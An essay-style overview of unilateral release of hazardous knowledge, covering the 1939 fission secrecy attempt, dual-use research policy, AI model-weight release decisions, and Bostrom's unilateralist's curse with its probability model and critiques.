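# Historical cases of unilateral release of hazardous knowledge and technology

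## What counts as unilateral release, and what it means for restraint to hold

In the first week of April 1939, the physicist Frédéric Joliot and his two collaborators in Paris considered a telegram from Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré in the United States, asking them not to publish their results on the splitting of uranium. Physicists at Columbia University in New York had already delayed their own papers for fear of what Nazi Germany might build. Joliot cabled back that he favored publishing, and the journal *Nature* published his team's next paper on 22 April.

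Joliot's choice is an example of unilateral release, in which one actor makes knowledge, a material or a tool available to others without the agreement of the others who could have done the same. The actor may be a person, a laboratory, a company or a government. Restraint is a decision by those able to release something to withhold, delay or limit it. Physicists, biologists and AI developers have all tried restraint since 1939, through private letters, a committee that read papers on behalf of the journals, a public moratorium, conditions on research money, and control over who may use an AI model.

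People can release knowledge unilaterally after careful thought and with good intentions. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart used letters and interviews to reconstruct the Paris episode. He found that Joliot discussed the telegram at length with his colleagues and had several reasons for his answer, including a belief in open science.

### Information hazards and dual-use research

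An information hazard is a risk of harm from the spread of true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term broadly in *Information Hazards* (2011), so that it covers both the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and a burglar's knowledge of when a family will be home. He left out false information because many of the ways it does damage are obvious. He also did not weigh the harms of knowledge against its benefits, so calling something an information hazard does not settle whether anyone should withhold it.

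Dual-use research produces results that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. For biology, the glossary of the World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) defines the term more exactly as work done for peaceful purposes whose products or findings someone could deliberately use to harm the health of people, animals, plants or the environment. A narrower class, dual-use research of concern, needs little or no modification before it can do harm.

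Dual-use research and information hazards overlap, but they are not the same. Research can be dual-use because of a material it produces, even if nobody publishes anything about it, and an information hazard can exist without any research. The WHO treats a hazard as a risk only once the likelihood and severity of harm are taken into account, whereas Bostrom defines information hazards as risks. Official rules do not always make clear which sense they intend. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) includes an information hazard among the consequences that can make research too dangerous to fund, but its list of definitions has no entry for the term.

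### Kinds of release

The smallest possible release is an idea, which nobody can take back once others have heard it. Bostrom gives the example of making a bomb from a fission reaction. A suitably prepared developer may need only that idea to work out the details alone. Demonstrating that something is possible has a similar effect, because others then know that the attempt is worth making.

A measured result adds a number or an observation. Joliot's paper of 22 April estimated that each uranium atom that splits releases between three and four neutrons, the particles that can go on to split further atoms. The true value is about 2.5, but the estimate still convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. According to Weart, it led scientists in Britain and Germany to send letters and warnings to their governments, which a later correction to the number could not have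 undone.

A full method contains what another group needs to repeat the work. Bostrom calls the danger of such specific detail a data hazard, and gives blueprints and genetic sequences as examples. Publishing a method is as permanent as publishing a result, and it also spares readers labour that might have delayed a copy by months or years. Redaction, which means publishing a paper's conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work, relies on that labour to delay copying.

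Physical materials are easier to recall, at least in principle, because a laboratory that knows who holds its samples can ask for their return or destruction. Recall stops working once the material breeds. In 1859 the grazier Thomas Austin had one or two dozen European rabbits sent from England to Australia, expecting them to do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) point out in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not.

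Model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, are information, but anyone with a copy can immediately run and alter the model without repeating the training that produced it. A developer can delete the original download, but copies on other people's computers remain.

With hosted access, users send requests to a model and receive answers, while the weights stay on computers that the developer or a partner controls. This is the easiest of these kinds of release to reverse, because the host can close an account or switch the model off. But users keep whatever they have already made with the model, and they still know that such a model is possible. Hosted access is called vetted access when the developer admits only users it has approved.

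Withholding information can also reveal something, because an adversary who notices the concealment may conclude that the hidden thing is valuable. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it. He uses the term "attention hazard" for cases where merely pointing to a potent idea adds to the danger, even if the idea is already in print. A group that announces it is withholding a method therefore still publishes the idea behind it.

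### How one actor can decide for everyone

Bostrom and colleagues define a unilateralist situation as one in which any member of a group can bring about or block an outcome that affects everyone, whatever the others decide. In one of their examples, twenty countries can each cool the planet by spraying particles into the air. Nineteen judge this unwise, but one judges it worthwhile and cools the planet. The most favourable estimate in the group determined the result, regardless of the majority or average opinion, and this can happen even if all twenty governments care only about the common good. The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for harmful steps to be taken too often in this way, and it grows with the number of actors able to take them.

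The opposite problem arises when a step needs everyone's agreement. Whoever has the least favourable estimate of the step's value decides the outcome, so good steps happen too rarely. Any one of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution that the other four support, and a treaty that every signatory must ratify fails if one does not.

An agreement to withhold something itself needs everyone's cooperation. Joliot's answer therefore not only released his team's result but also ended the agreement, since the Columbia physicists soon asked their own journal to print the papers they had held up. Publication does more lasting damage than a veto, because a vetoed resolution can be put to another vote but a published method can't be made secret again.

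A single actor may lose the power to release something alone if there is a control point, which is a person or body through which most releases must pass, such as a journal editor, a funder or the company hosting a model. In 1939 nearly all important American physics papers went through John Tate, editor of the *Physical Review*, and the physicists who wanted secrecy brought him into their plan. But Tate controlled only his own journal, and the French were sending their work to *Nature*.

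Many biology editors voluntarily check manuscripts for possible misuse, but the practice varies across publishers, and no international standard exists for weighing the risks of dual-use research against its benefits, according to the WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026). Funders have more power to restrict research. The US government now forbids its agencies to fund research that makes biological agents more dangerous in any of seven listed ways, and an institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The same policy strongly encourages, but does not require, institutions without federal funding to set up equivalent oversight, and it only suggests that journal editors consider stricter review.

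### The test for whether restraint held

We can compare the cases by asking who was able to release the knowledge or technology, what exactly they withheld and until when, who could enforce the restraint, and what ended it.

Participants often misjudge who else could release the information. In early 1939 the Paris team believed that laboratories everywhere were looking for the neutrons that uranium gives off, but by Weart's count only the Columbia physicists were doing a similar experiment. That count omits Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who, as Bostrom and colleagues relate, noticed the same effect in 1939 and at first resolved to tell nobody. Outsiders easily miss someone who has the knowledge but stays silent. The number of possible releasers can also grow through replication, in which another group independently produces what was withheld. In the late 1970s probably only four governments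 knew how the hydrogen bomb worked, and none had disclosed it, when staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* worked it out for themselves and printed it.

A restraint can cover less than its reputation suggests. In his telegram, Weisskopf proposed only a delay in printing papers. Physicists would continue experimenting, submit papers to journals to establish who had been first, and share manuscripts among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Showing a draft to a colleague at one of those laboratories would therefore not have breached the proposed restraint.

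The end point matters just as much, because without one nobody can tell whether restraint was broken or ended as agreed. The telegram proposed delaying printing until it was certain that no harm would follow, but it named no one to decide when that was. The American microbiologists who halted some of their own experiments in 1974 said they would wait until scientists had met to discuss the safety of the work, which anyone could check.

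Enforcement depends on whether anyone can stop a release, punish it afterwards or only advise against it. A restraint can end because it expires on schedule, its members agree to lift it, one of them breaks it, or an outsider replicates the work and leaves nothing to withhold. Accounts of why a restraint ended can differ. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history of the bomb project, attributes Joliot's refusal to a single letter in the *Physical Review*, while Weart finds several causes.

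Restraint held if nobody released the knowledge or technology it covered before the date or condition set for its end. If a laboratory that never joined an agreement publishes a result that every member has withheld, restraint has failed even though the members kept their promises. Publishing something outside the agreed scope is not a failure of restraint, even if the members object to it.

Whether restraint held is a separate question from whether it was worthwhile. Suppose three research groups find the same fault in a common hospital pump and agree to say nothing for ninety days while the manufacturer prepares a repair. All three stay silent, so restraint holds. But if hospitals could have switched to another pump on the first day, and patients were harmed in the meantime, the silence may have done more harm than it prevented. If one group had published on day sixty, restraint would have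 failed, though sixty days might still have been long enough to repair most of the pumps.

Real cases divide in the same way. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. Restraint failed, but Bostrom and colleagues, who argue for more deference to the group, concede that his staying silent might seem the worse outcome.

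### The main cases

In 1939, physicists studying fission relied on a private agreement among laboratories, with nobody to enforce it. A year later Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded American journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. In 1974, American microbiologists announced a moratorium, an agreed temporary halt, on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms.

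In 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) reviewed two finished papers on how the H5N1 bird flu virus might spread between mammals, and recommended redacting them. The board advises the government but cannot forbid publication. Later rules for biology, including the 2026 US policy, moved the main decision to funders, who can refuse a project before it produces any results to withhold.

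The two AI cases concern tools that their developers had already built. In 2019 OpenAI released the weights of its language model GPT-2 in four stages over nine months, from the smallest version to the largest. In 2026 Anthropic withheld the weights of its model Claude Mythos and offered access to vetted users instead.

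## Why release becomes likelier as more actors are able to make it

The unilateralist's curse gets worse as more actors become able to release something, even if all of them are careful and well-meaning. Bostrom and colleagues built a simple mathematical model of how fast the risk grows.

### The model

In a simple model, N actors can each release something whose true value to the world is V*, which is positive if release would do more good than harm and negative if it would do more harm. No actor knows V*. Each has an estimate, equal to V* plus a random error d, and releases if that estimate is above zero. The estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, and their errors are independent, so one actor's error is no guide to another's.

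Now take a harmful release, with V* below zero. An actor correctly holds back unless the error is large enough to push the estimate above zero, which requires d to be greater than −V*. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, each actor holds back with probability F(−V*). Independent probabilities multiply, so all N actors hold back with probability F(−V*)^N. The probability that at least one of them releases is therefore:

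P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

As more actors become able to make a release, the probability that at least one of them does so approaches 1, unless the release is so harmful that even the largest possible error in judging it could not make it look good.

The table gives P for errors that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1.

| Number of actors | Mildly harmful (V* = −0.5) | Harmful (V* = −1) | Very harmful (V* = −2) |
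|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| 4 | 77% | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 84% | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 21% |
| 20 | over 99% | 97% | 37% |

In the middle column, a single actor makes the harmful release 16% of the time. With twenty actors, each just as careful, at least one almost always makes it.

Very harmful releases are rarer, because it takes a bigger mistake to make them look good. How much rarer depends on how large the harm is compared with a typical error. If the actors understand a technology so poorly that their errors are twice as spread out, the chances of release for a V* of −2 become those in the middle column.

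The group knows more than any of its members. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, implies that a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that each member is right more often than not and their errors are independent. With V* at −1, five actors deciding by majority vote would go wrong only about 3% of the time. With the same estimates, they go wrong 58% of the time when each can act alone, because the highest estimate then decides the outcome. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win it and pays too much.

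### When a good step needs everyone

The same arithmetic applies when any one actor can block a step. Suppose the step is good (V* = +1) but all five actors must agree to it. If each correctly judges it worthwhile 84% of the time, all five agree only 42% of the time, while a majority vote would approve it 97% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the problem with the Norse god Baldr, who could leave the underworld only if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused, so he had to stay.

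For the same reason, five well-meaning laboratories may fail to agree to withhold a dangerous result, even when doing so would clearly help.

Many arrangements fall between these extremes. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigning on behalf of AI systems that might deserve moral consideration, points out that a group can have much the same problem when a step takes two willing actors instead of one. In the example with V* at −1, the chance that at least two of the five actors wrongly favour release is about 18%, compared with 58% for at least one. Requiring a second actor's agreement therefore gives considerable protection, but less in a larger group. With ten actors, the chance of two or more doing so rises to 49%.

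### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a general rule, the principle of conformity, under which an actor in a unilateralist situation should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. People who can block something alone should likewise become less willing to block it. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to follow the rule.

The simplest remedy is for the actors to share what they know. If the five actors in the example averaged their estimates and acted on the result, they would make the harmful release only about 1% of the time. Criticism from others also helps by making each actor more accurate. The essay on digital minds describes ten hypothetical organizations that each have a 10% chance of misjudging a hard case, so the chance that at least one does is 65%. If internal and external review cut each organization's error rate to 3%, that chance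 would fall to about 26%.

However, deliberation is hard to arrange for hazardous knowledge. The actors may not know who the others are, and asking a colleague whether to reveal a discovery can mean revealing it to that colleague. The actors may also disagree even after hearing all the same evidence.

An actor who cannot consult anyone can still allow for how likely it is that their own estimate of the release's value is the most optimistic. Their decision to release makes a difference only if nobody else releases, so they should suppose that all the others have judged the release harmful, treat that judgement as evidence, and ask whether the release still looks worthwhile. Sensible bidders at an auction make a similar correction when they bid less than they think the object is worth.

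Bostrom and colleagues calculated how much extra caution this requires in a simple case. The values of possible releases and the actors' errors in estimating them both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. All the actors know this and follow the same rule. With two actors, each should release only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. Four actors using that threshold would make the harmful release in the example about 9% of the time, instead of 50%. They would rarely miss a good release, because any one of them can still make it. If the true value were +1, at least one would release about 94% of the time.

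The game-theory essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that fully rational altruists would not usually all follow their own estimates. Suppose three scientists are each 75% likely to judge correctly whether publishing a paper would do good, and good and harmful papers are equally common. If one scientist thinks the paper would do good and the other two disagree, the chance that it would is only 25%, so the optimist should stay silent unless missing a good paper would be much worse than publishing a harmful one. But if everyone reasons this way, they will all stay silent whatever they think, and their silence will no longer be evidence about the paper.

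The essay proposes that each scientist who favours publication should publish only some of the time. With fifteen scientists, the probability should be about 15% for each one in favour. A harmful paper then comes out about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone followed their own opinion, and the figure does not approach 100% as more scientists are added. A majority vote of the fifteen would do much better, reaching the wrong decision only about 2% of the time.

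The remaining remedy is for actors to defer in action while keeping their own opinions, or as Bostrom and colleagues put it, to "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule works fairly well. If only the tallest member of the group may decide, the chance of the harmful release goes back to 16%, however large the group is. More realistically, actors could follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or act on how they think a vote would go. Laws help less when the actors are in different countries, because the most permissive country can then decide for everyone.

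A vote also requires deciding who should take part. Counting only those able to make the release leaves out the people it would affect. It also leaves out anyone who could have developed the same ability but chose not to because they thought it dangerous, which tilts the vote towards release. Yet outsiders cannot judge a secret without learning it. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas suggested in a 2013 working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, that insiders could imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew the secret. This avoids a leak, but it relies on insiders to guess fairly what other people would think.

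### Shared errors

The model's least realistic assumption is that actors make errors independently. Scientists in the same field read the same papers and may all lack the same crucial fact. If everyone made exactly the same error, five actors would behave like one, and the chance of a harmful release would stay at 16%.

Shared errors therefore weaken both the curse and its best remedies. If the five actors' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the chance that at least one makes the harmful release falls from 58% to about 30%, but the chance that a majority vote goes wrong rises from 3% to about 14%. Voting is still better than letting each actor decide, but a unanimous group deserves much less confidence than it would if its members' errors were independent.

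Correlations of this size occur, at least among AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, on 568 forecasting questions. Overlapping training data is one likely reason. The questions did not concern release decisions, and the models may have seen some of the answers in training. Still, laboratories that relied on such models for advice about a release could easily make the same mistake at the same time.

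Errors can also be biased. People tend to overrate their own ideas, for example, and this optimism makes even a single actor more likely to release something harmful. A pessimistic bias counteracts the unilateralist's curse, though a large enough group will usually still include someone optimistic enough to act.

### An unknown number of actors

An actor needs to know roughly how many others could make the same release to correct their estimate properly. Suppose ten actors each believe there is only one other, and so use the threshold of 0.54. At least one of them will make the harmful release in the example 47% of the time, compared with 12% if there really were only two actors.

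Altruists who overestimate how many others could release the same information become too cautious, since each adjusts for people who do not exist. Among competitors, the same mistake can encourage release, because if someone else is bound to publish soon, keeping quiet seems only to lose the credit. This kind of mistake matters in practice, since the Paris physicists of 1939 greatly overestimated how many laboratories were doing their experiment.

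The risk of release also depends on how many times each actor makes the decision. If the same five actors reconsider a year later, and their new judgements are independent of their first, they have had ten chances to make a mistake, and the risk is 82%. In practice, people's later judgements resemble their earlier ones, so the risk grows more slowly, but a longer period of restraint still gives each actor more opportunities to change their mind.

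### Rivalry for credit

Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone wants what is best for the world. But a scientist who publishes first may also gain a reputation, a job or a prize, and a company may gain customers. If this private reward is worth half a unit on the same scale as V*, each actor will release something even if they believe it is slightly harmful, and the chance of release in the five-actor example rises from 58% to 84%. Asking these actors to correct for optimism would not solve the problem, because some of them already know that the release is harmful and would make it for the reward.

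Rivalry can also make restraint depend on what each side expects of the other. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) discusses whether AI companies should let AI systems design their own successors. Some people see the decision as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if nobody went ahead, but each party gains by going ahead whatever the others do. Conitzer reports that others disagree.

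When two laboratories have the same dangerous result and the first publication does all the harm, each laboratory's decision depends on whether it values the credit more than it fears the harm to itself. If it values the credit more, it will publish even when it is sure that its rival will stay silent, and only a penalty or a control point can stop it. A laboratory that fears the harm more will publish only if it expects its rival to do so first. A believable promise of silence from the rival may then be enough to stop it, which gives private agreements a chance of working.

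Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models the release of an AI system that both attackers and defenders could use. Withholding it delays only those who cannot get something similar elsewhere, through theft, their own research or a competitor. Each independent route shortens the delay. Commey assumes that success is equally likely at any moment, so if each of two routes would take two years on average, having both cuts the average wait to one year. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding gives attackers a longer period of advantage. Commey does not conclude that release is therefore better, since it would also help casual misusers who have no other route, and nobody can recall the copies.

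### What people do in experiments

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) tested how people behave when anyone in a group can impose a risky outcome on all of them. Its eight main experiments had 1,518 participants. Some were elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, who responded to imagined scenarios, while members of the public played games for money. Members of each group shared a goal but had different information. The researchers were interested in decisions like whether to publish the horsepox genome, which one team could make for everyone.

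Participants often acted when their own information made the risky option look only slightly better, without allowing enough for what others might know. The model predicts this mistake. But participants also feared being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and sometimes held back when acting seemed the better choice. Overall they acted alone too often, though this fear reduced the problem when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

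In one of the games, a reward was in one of two boxes. The group opened box A unless somebody chose box B, and each player had a private clue of known reliability. In *Unilateralist*, Baldava built a simulation with approximate figures from this game. In a group of three, players would choose box B if their clue was at least about 76% reliable, close to the ideal threshold of 75%. In a group of forty, their threshold was about 77%, although the ideal had risen to 96%. Players hardly adjusted to group size, which suggests that the curse will be much worse in a large research field than in a small one.

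Auction experiments point to the same mistake. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) analyses results that Holt and Sherman published in 1994. In an auction with a winner's curse, people bid 3.78 on average, while fully correcting for the curse would have meant bidding about 3.00. In another version, where the same mistake should make people bid too little, they bid 0.74 instead of about 1.00. When there was no curse to correct for, they bid almost exactly the right amount, so they were probably not simply reckless.

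Experience may help actors decide rationally. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites 2003 research by Hendricks and colleagues, which found that firms' bids in federal auctions were impressively rational. Those firms could learn from one auction to the next, whereas few scientists face more than one decision about a dangerous discovery.

An AI model given the decision might make the same error. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) found that language models that won simulated sealed-bid auctions lost money on average, and their losses grew from 2.54 with four bidders to 5.55 with seven.

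### Does history favour conformity?

Bostrom and colleagues raise an objection to their own principle of conformity, which is that much of what people now consider progress began with individuals who defied the opinion of their time. In their 2013 working paper, they admitted that the principle could imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, an implication they called embarrassing. The published version of 2016 leaves out Galileo but keeps Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, which his colleagues would probably have forbidden if they had voted on it.

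One of several replies to the objection is that history may give a false impression, because people remember the rebels who turned out to be right and forget those who did minor damage. This is plausible, but nobody has counted the forgotten cases, so it casts doubt on the objection without refuting it.

Another reply is that past societies punished independent thinking so heavily that the curse did some good by offsetting that pressure. Bostrom and colleagues think the pressure has weakened in science, where originality now wins prizes, and that the curse may therefore do more harm than it once did. But if some of the old pressure remains, removing the curse alone could make decisions worse. In the working paper, they compare this to putting a new boot on one foot while leaving an old moccasin on the other.

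Humanity may also have been lucky. The working paper suggests that centuries of scientific risk-taking might amount to one large bet on the benefits of knowledge that happened to pay off. A single win would not show that the bet was wise, or that the next discovery will be as harmless.

For Ellsberg, they suggest widening the imagined vote to include the public, many of whom would have wanted the documents released. This avoids the unwelcome conclusion that he should not have released them, but it also makes the principle easier to evade, because someone who wants to publish a dangerous method can usually think of a group that would approve.

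The working paper also raises the worry that conformity helps powerful groups cooperate, whatever their aims. Members of a criminal cartel might each believe that they serve the common good, and society is better off if any of them can break with the group. The same could be true of a few companies or governments that agree to keep a technology to themselves.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions often solve the problem. He argues that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that might have side effects should almost certainly pass it on, even though rivals may have rejected it, because many later stages of testing exist to catch dangerous drugs. Markets similarly benefit from entrepreneurs who try ideas that most people think will fail.

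Armstrong therefore thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, where such safeguards are missing. Publishing hazardous knowledge often meets all three conditions. It also lacks the later stages that make the malaria researcher's decision safe, because nobody can test a published method and then withdraw it.

In *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, Hornbein argues that in most areas the benefits of acting alone far outweigh the costs. He points to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 dismissed a false warning of an American missile attack, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. He also names Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery. He thinks loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding better ideas already hold people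 back, and that a general principle of conformity would only hold them back more. He would rather people argue about the specific harms of a proposed action.

Several of these examples do not fit the model. Schindler and Tubman were resisting people who did not share their goals, so there was no common aim for the group to be mistaken about. A reader who replied to Hornbein made the same point about Galileo and Ellsberg. Petrov prevented a possible escalation by declining to report the warning as real, so his case does not support taking dangerous steps more readily. Semmelweis fits better, but other doctors could try washing their hands and stop if it did not work.

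Another reader answered that people should think independently but act together, since a majority that takes all its opinions from one leader is no better informed than the leader. This approach keeps much of what Hornbein values and makes a vote more reliable by reducing shared errors.

Hornbein accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution, but he believes that its dangers are widely understood and that well-meaning people acting alone play at most a minor part. The history of nuclear secrets makes this doubtful. Joliot acted partly from a belief in open science, Rotblat eventually revealed his discovery to colleagues for what he considered the public good, and the staff of *The Progressive* published their hydrogen bomb article because they thought secrecy was feeding the Cold War.

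## The private agreement on fission secrecy in 1939

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the two halves fly apart with a great deal of energy. Physicists who heard of this in January 1939 wondered whether the split also released neutrons. If it did, and if on average more than one of them split another nucleus, the reaction would grow on its own. Some neutrons always escape or are absorbed by other materials, so a chain reaction needs comfortably more than one from each fission. Leo Szilard wanted to keep the exact number of neutrons per fission out of print more than any other result.

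Szilard was a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis and was living without a job in a hotel opposite Columbia University. He had no authority over anyone. The private agreement he proposed among laboratories outside the dictatorships would depend only on trust and the members' interest in each other's results.

### How the agreement was supposed to work

Weisskopf proposed by telegram that laboratories submit papers to journals, delay their printing and exchange manuscripts. Submission fixed the date of a discovery, so participating laboratories would give up publicity for a while but keep their claim to have been first. They would also see results that outsiders could not.

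Szilard counted on this exchange to attract participants. He argued that if Columbia stayed silent while the French kept publishing, the French would eventually have to join, because Columbia would know their results without sharing its own.

The plan had no penalty for staying out. Any outside laboratory able to do the experiment could publish the same result, and the members would then have given up public credit for nothing. The physicist Eugene Wigner, a friend of Szilard's, raised this worry when he asked Paul Dirac in Cambridge for support. He wrote that the Americans were willing to cooperate but might lose out if scientists elsewhere published and they did not. A refusal by any capable group could therefore block the agreement.

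### The proposal of 1935

Szilard had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone knew that uranium could split. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. Weart found in Szilard's papers that he told one professor in 1935 that scientists in the field would need something like a conspiracy. He also wrote to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, suggesting that physicists share dangerous results only with nuclear researchers in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries.

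Leading British physicists suspected that Szilard wanted the patent for money, and they found scientific secrecy alien. They also thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the reactions he had in mind at the time. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. After hearing about fission, he cancelled the withdrawal by telegram on 26 January 1939.

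Szilard had told Lindemann that many people would think it too early to act until it was too late. His own patent shows why this is hard to avoid. In 1935 he was asking colleagues to stop publishing because of a danger that nobody could demonstrate. By the time someone could, physicists in several countries were already working on fission.

Lindemann remembered the proposal differently. In a 1945 letter reproduced in *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945*, he recalled that Szilard had wanted scientists to agree not to help with any lethal use of chain reactions. Scientists could have kept that agreement and still published openly. The 1935 letter is better evidence of what Szilard proposed that year, though he may have suggested both.

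### February and March 1939

Szilard learned of fission from Wigner in January. In *America 1938 through November 1940* (1960), a draft chapter of a memoir, he recalled that he immediately wanted to find out quickly whether fission released neutrons. He also wanted to contact every laboratory in America, England and France that might try the same experiment, so that the three countries could keep a positive result to themselves.

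Szilard first had to persuade Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, who had just arrived from Italy. Fermi's first response to the idea of secrecy was "Nuts!" In Szilard's account, Fermi said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps ten per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi were both trying to be cautious, Fermi by playing down something unlikely and he himself by assuming the worst and preparing for it.

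On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publication but had decided nothing. He would send a cable if they took definite steps, and his letter was only meant to make such a cable understandable. He added that if Joliot came to favour secrecy, the Americans would take his opinion very seriously. Szilard later described the letter as a proposal that Joliot help keep any positive results secret, but the text, which survives in their correspondence, is much weaker than that.

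Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, asking him to help another Italian refugee. He mentioned that he was studying fission, as he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was, and said nothing about secrecy. A reader in Paris would naturally conclude that Fermi intended to publish.

Weeks passed without a cable, and Joliot's collaborator Lew Kowarski recalled that the team assumed the Americans had dropped the idea. In mid-March *Nature* printed the team's finding that fission releases neutrons. Publishing it did not break an agreement, because Joliot had not promised anything.

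Physicists at Columbia had the same result by then. Szilard had borrowed $2,000 from an inventor friend to rent a gram of radium, and on 3 March he and Walter Zinn detected neutrons from fission. Fermi's group found them with a different experiment. Together the two groups estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, as the physicists were finishing their papers. The physicists still sent the papers to the *Physical Review* the next day.

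Three days later, Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, met Fermi in Washington and pressed him to hold the papers back. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality. After a long discussion, he said this was a democracy and he would accept the majority's wish. He arranged for the journal to delay printing the papers indefinitely.

Fermi kept his opinion but went along with the group's decision, a rare example of one of the remedies for the unilateralist's curse. The decision also depended heavily on who voted. Secrecy won by two to one among the three men in Washington, but Rabi later told Szilard that nobody else in the Columbia group wanted it.

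The concession ended soon afterward, when Fermi learned of the French paper in *Nature* and concluded that there was no secret left to keep. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. Unable to agree, they left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department, who was slow to decide.

### The telegrams

On 31 March, without waiting for Pegram, Victor Weisskopf of Szilard's circle cabled the plan to Hans Halban, a close friend who worked with Joliot. The same day he cabled Patrick Blackett, a leading British physicist, to ask whether *Nature* and the Royal Society's *Proceedings* would also delay papers on fission. Blackett and his colleague John Cockcroft promptly agreed to support the plan and expected both journals to cooperate.

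Niels Bohr, who was visiting the United States, also agreed, although he doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep important results from military experts. He drafted a letter telling his institute in Copenhagen to cable him any results and wait for his answer before publishing. Merle Tuve's group in Washington promised to withhold future papers, and Maurice Goldhaber in Illinois joined too. Weart judges that the effort very nearly succeeded and mainly lacked the consent of the French.

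The French reply came around 5 April. Joliot, Halban and Kowarski called the proposal very reasonable but said it was too late. They pointed out that Szilard's promised cable had never arrived. They had also just learned of a 24 February report by Science Service, an American news agency, that Richard Roberts of Tuve's group had seen neutrons from uranium.

Szilard cabled back that Roberts had found something else, a small number of harmless neutrons that appear seconds after fission. Tuve's group had in any case promised to cooperate. Szilard then asked whether Joliot would delay his papers or thought that everyone should now publish everything. This gave Joliot a say over Columbia's papers as well as his own. Joliot answered that he thought they should publish now, and on 7 April his team sent *Nature* its estimate of the number of neutrons per fission.

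Pegram then decided in favor of publication, and Szilard informed Joliot by cable. On 15 April the *Physical Review* printed the delayed papers, including *Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons in the Interaction of Slow Neutrons* (Szilard and Zinn, 1939). The French estimate appeared a week later. Restraint failed even though no member of the agreement had broken a promise, because the French group, which had refused to join, was about to publish the number the others were withholding.

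Accounts differ on what ended the attempt. In his draft chapter, Szilard wrote that it collapsed when Joliot published and declined to cooperate, and *Leo Szilard*, an official Department of Energy biography, gives much the same explanation. But in a longer account recorded on tape, Szilard leaves the telegrams to Paris out of the ending and focuses on Pegram. Rabi had discovered that Goldhaber in Illinois knew about the Columbia experiments and concluded that the secret was already out. But Szilard himself had told Goldhaber, under a pledge of secrecy. According to Szilard, Pegram allowed publication because of this misunderstanding.

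Weart's version fits the dated documents best. He thinks Joliot's refusal and the French paper in March doomed the plan, and that Pegram then judged secrecy hopeless without knowing how much support Szilard's friends had won elsewhere. Rabi's mistake may still have influenced Pegram. If so, the arrangement's secrecy undermined it, because Pegram could not tell whether someone who knew the results was a member or had learned them through a leak.

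### Why Joliot refused

The evidence about Joliot's motives comes from a letter he wrote to Szilard on 19 April, less than two weeks after the refusal, and from what members of his team remembered decades later. Weart based much of his account on these recollections, some of which come from testimony that Kowarski gave in 1967 to an American board deciding on compensation for patents.

In the letter, Joliot said that he had been among the first to understand Szilard's reasons and that he certainly supported an agreement in principle. But he wrote that it would be effective only if it included every laboratory able to work on the question. He added that scientific journals and newspapers, in France and abroad, were already explaining that fission might release usable energy. He said these were his only reasons.

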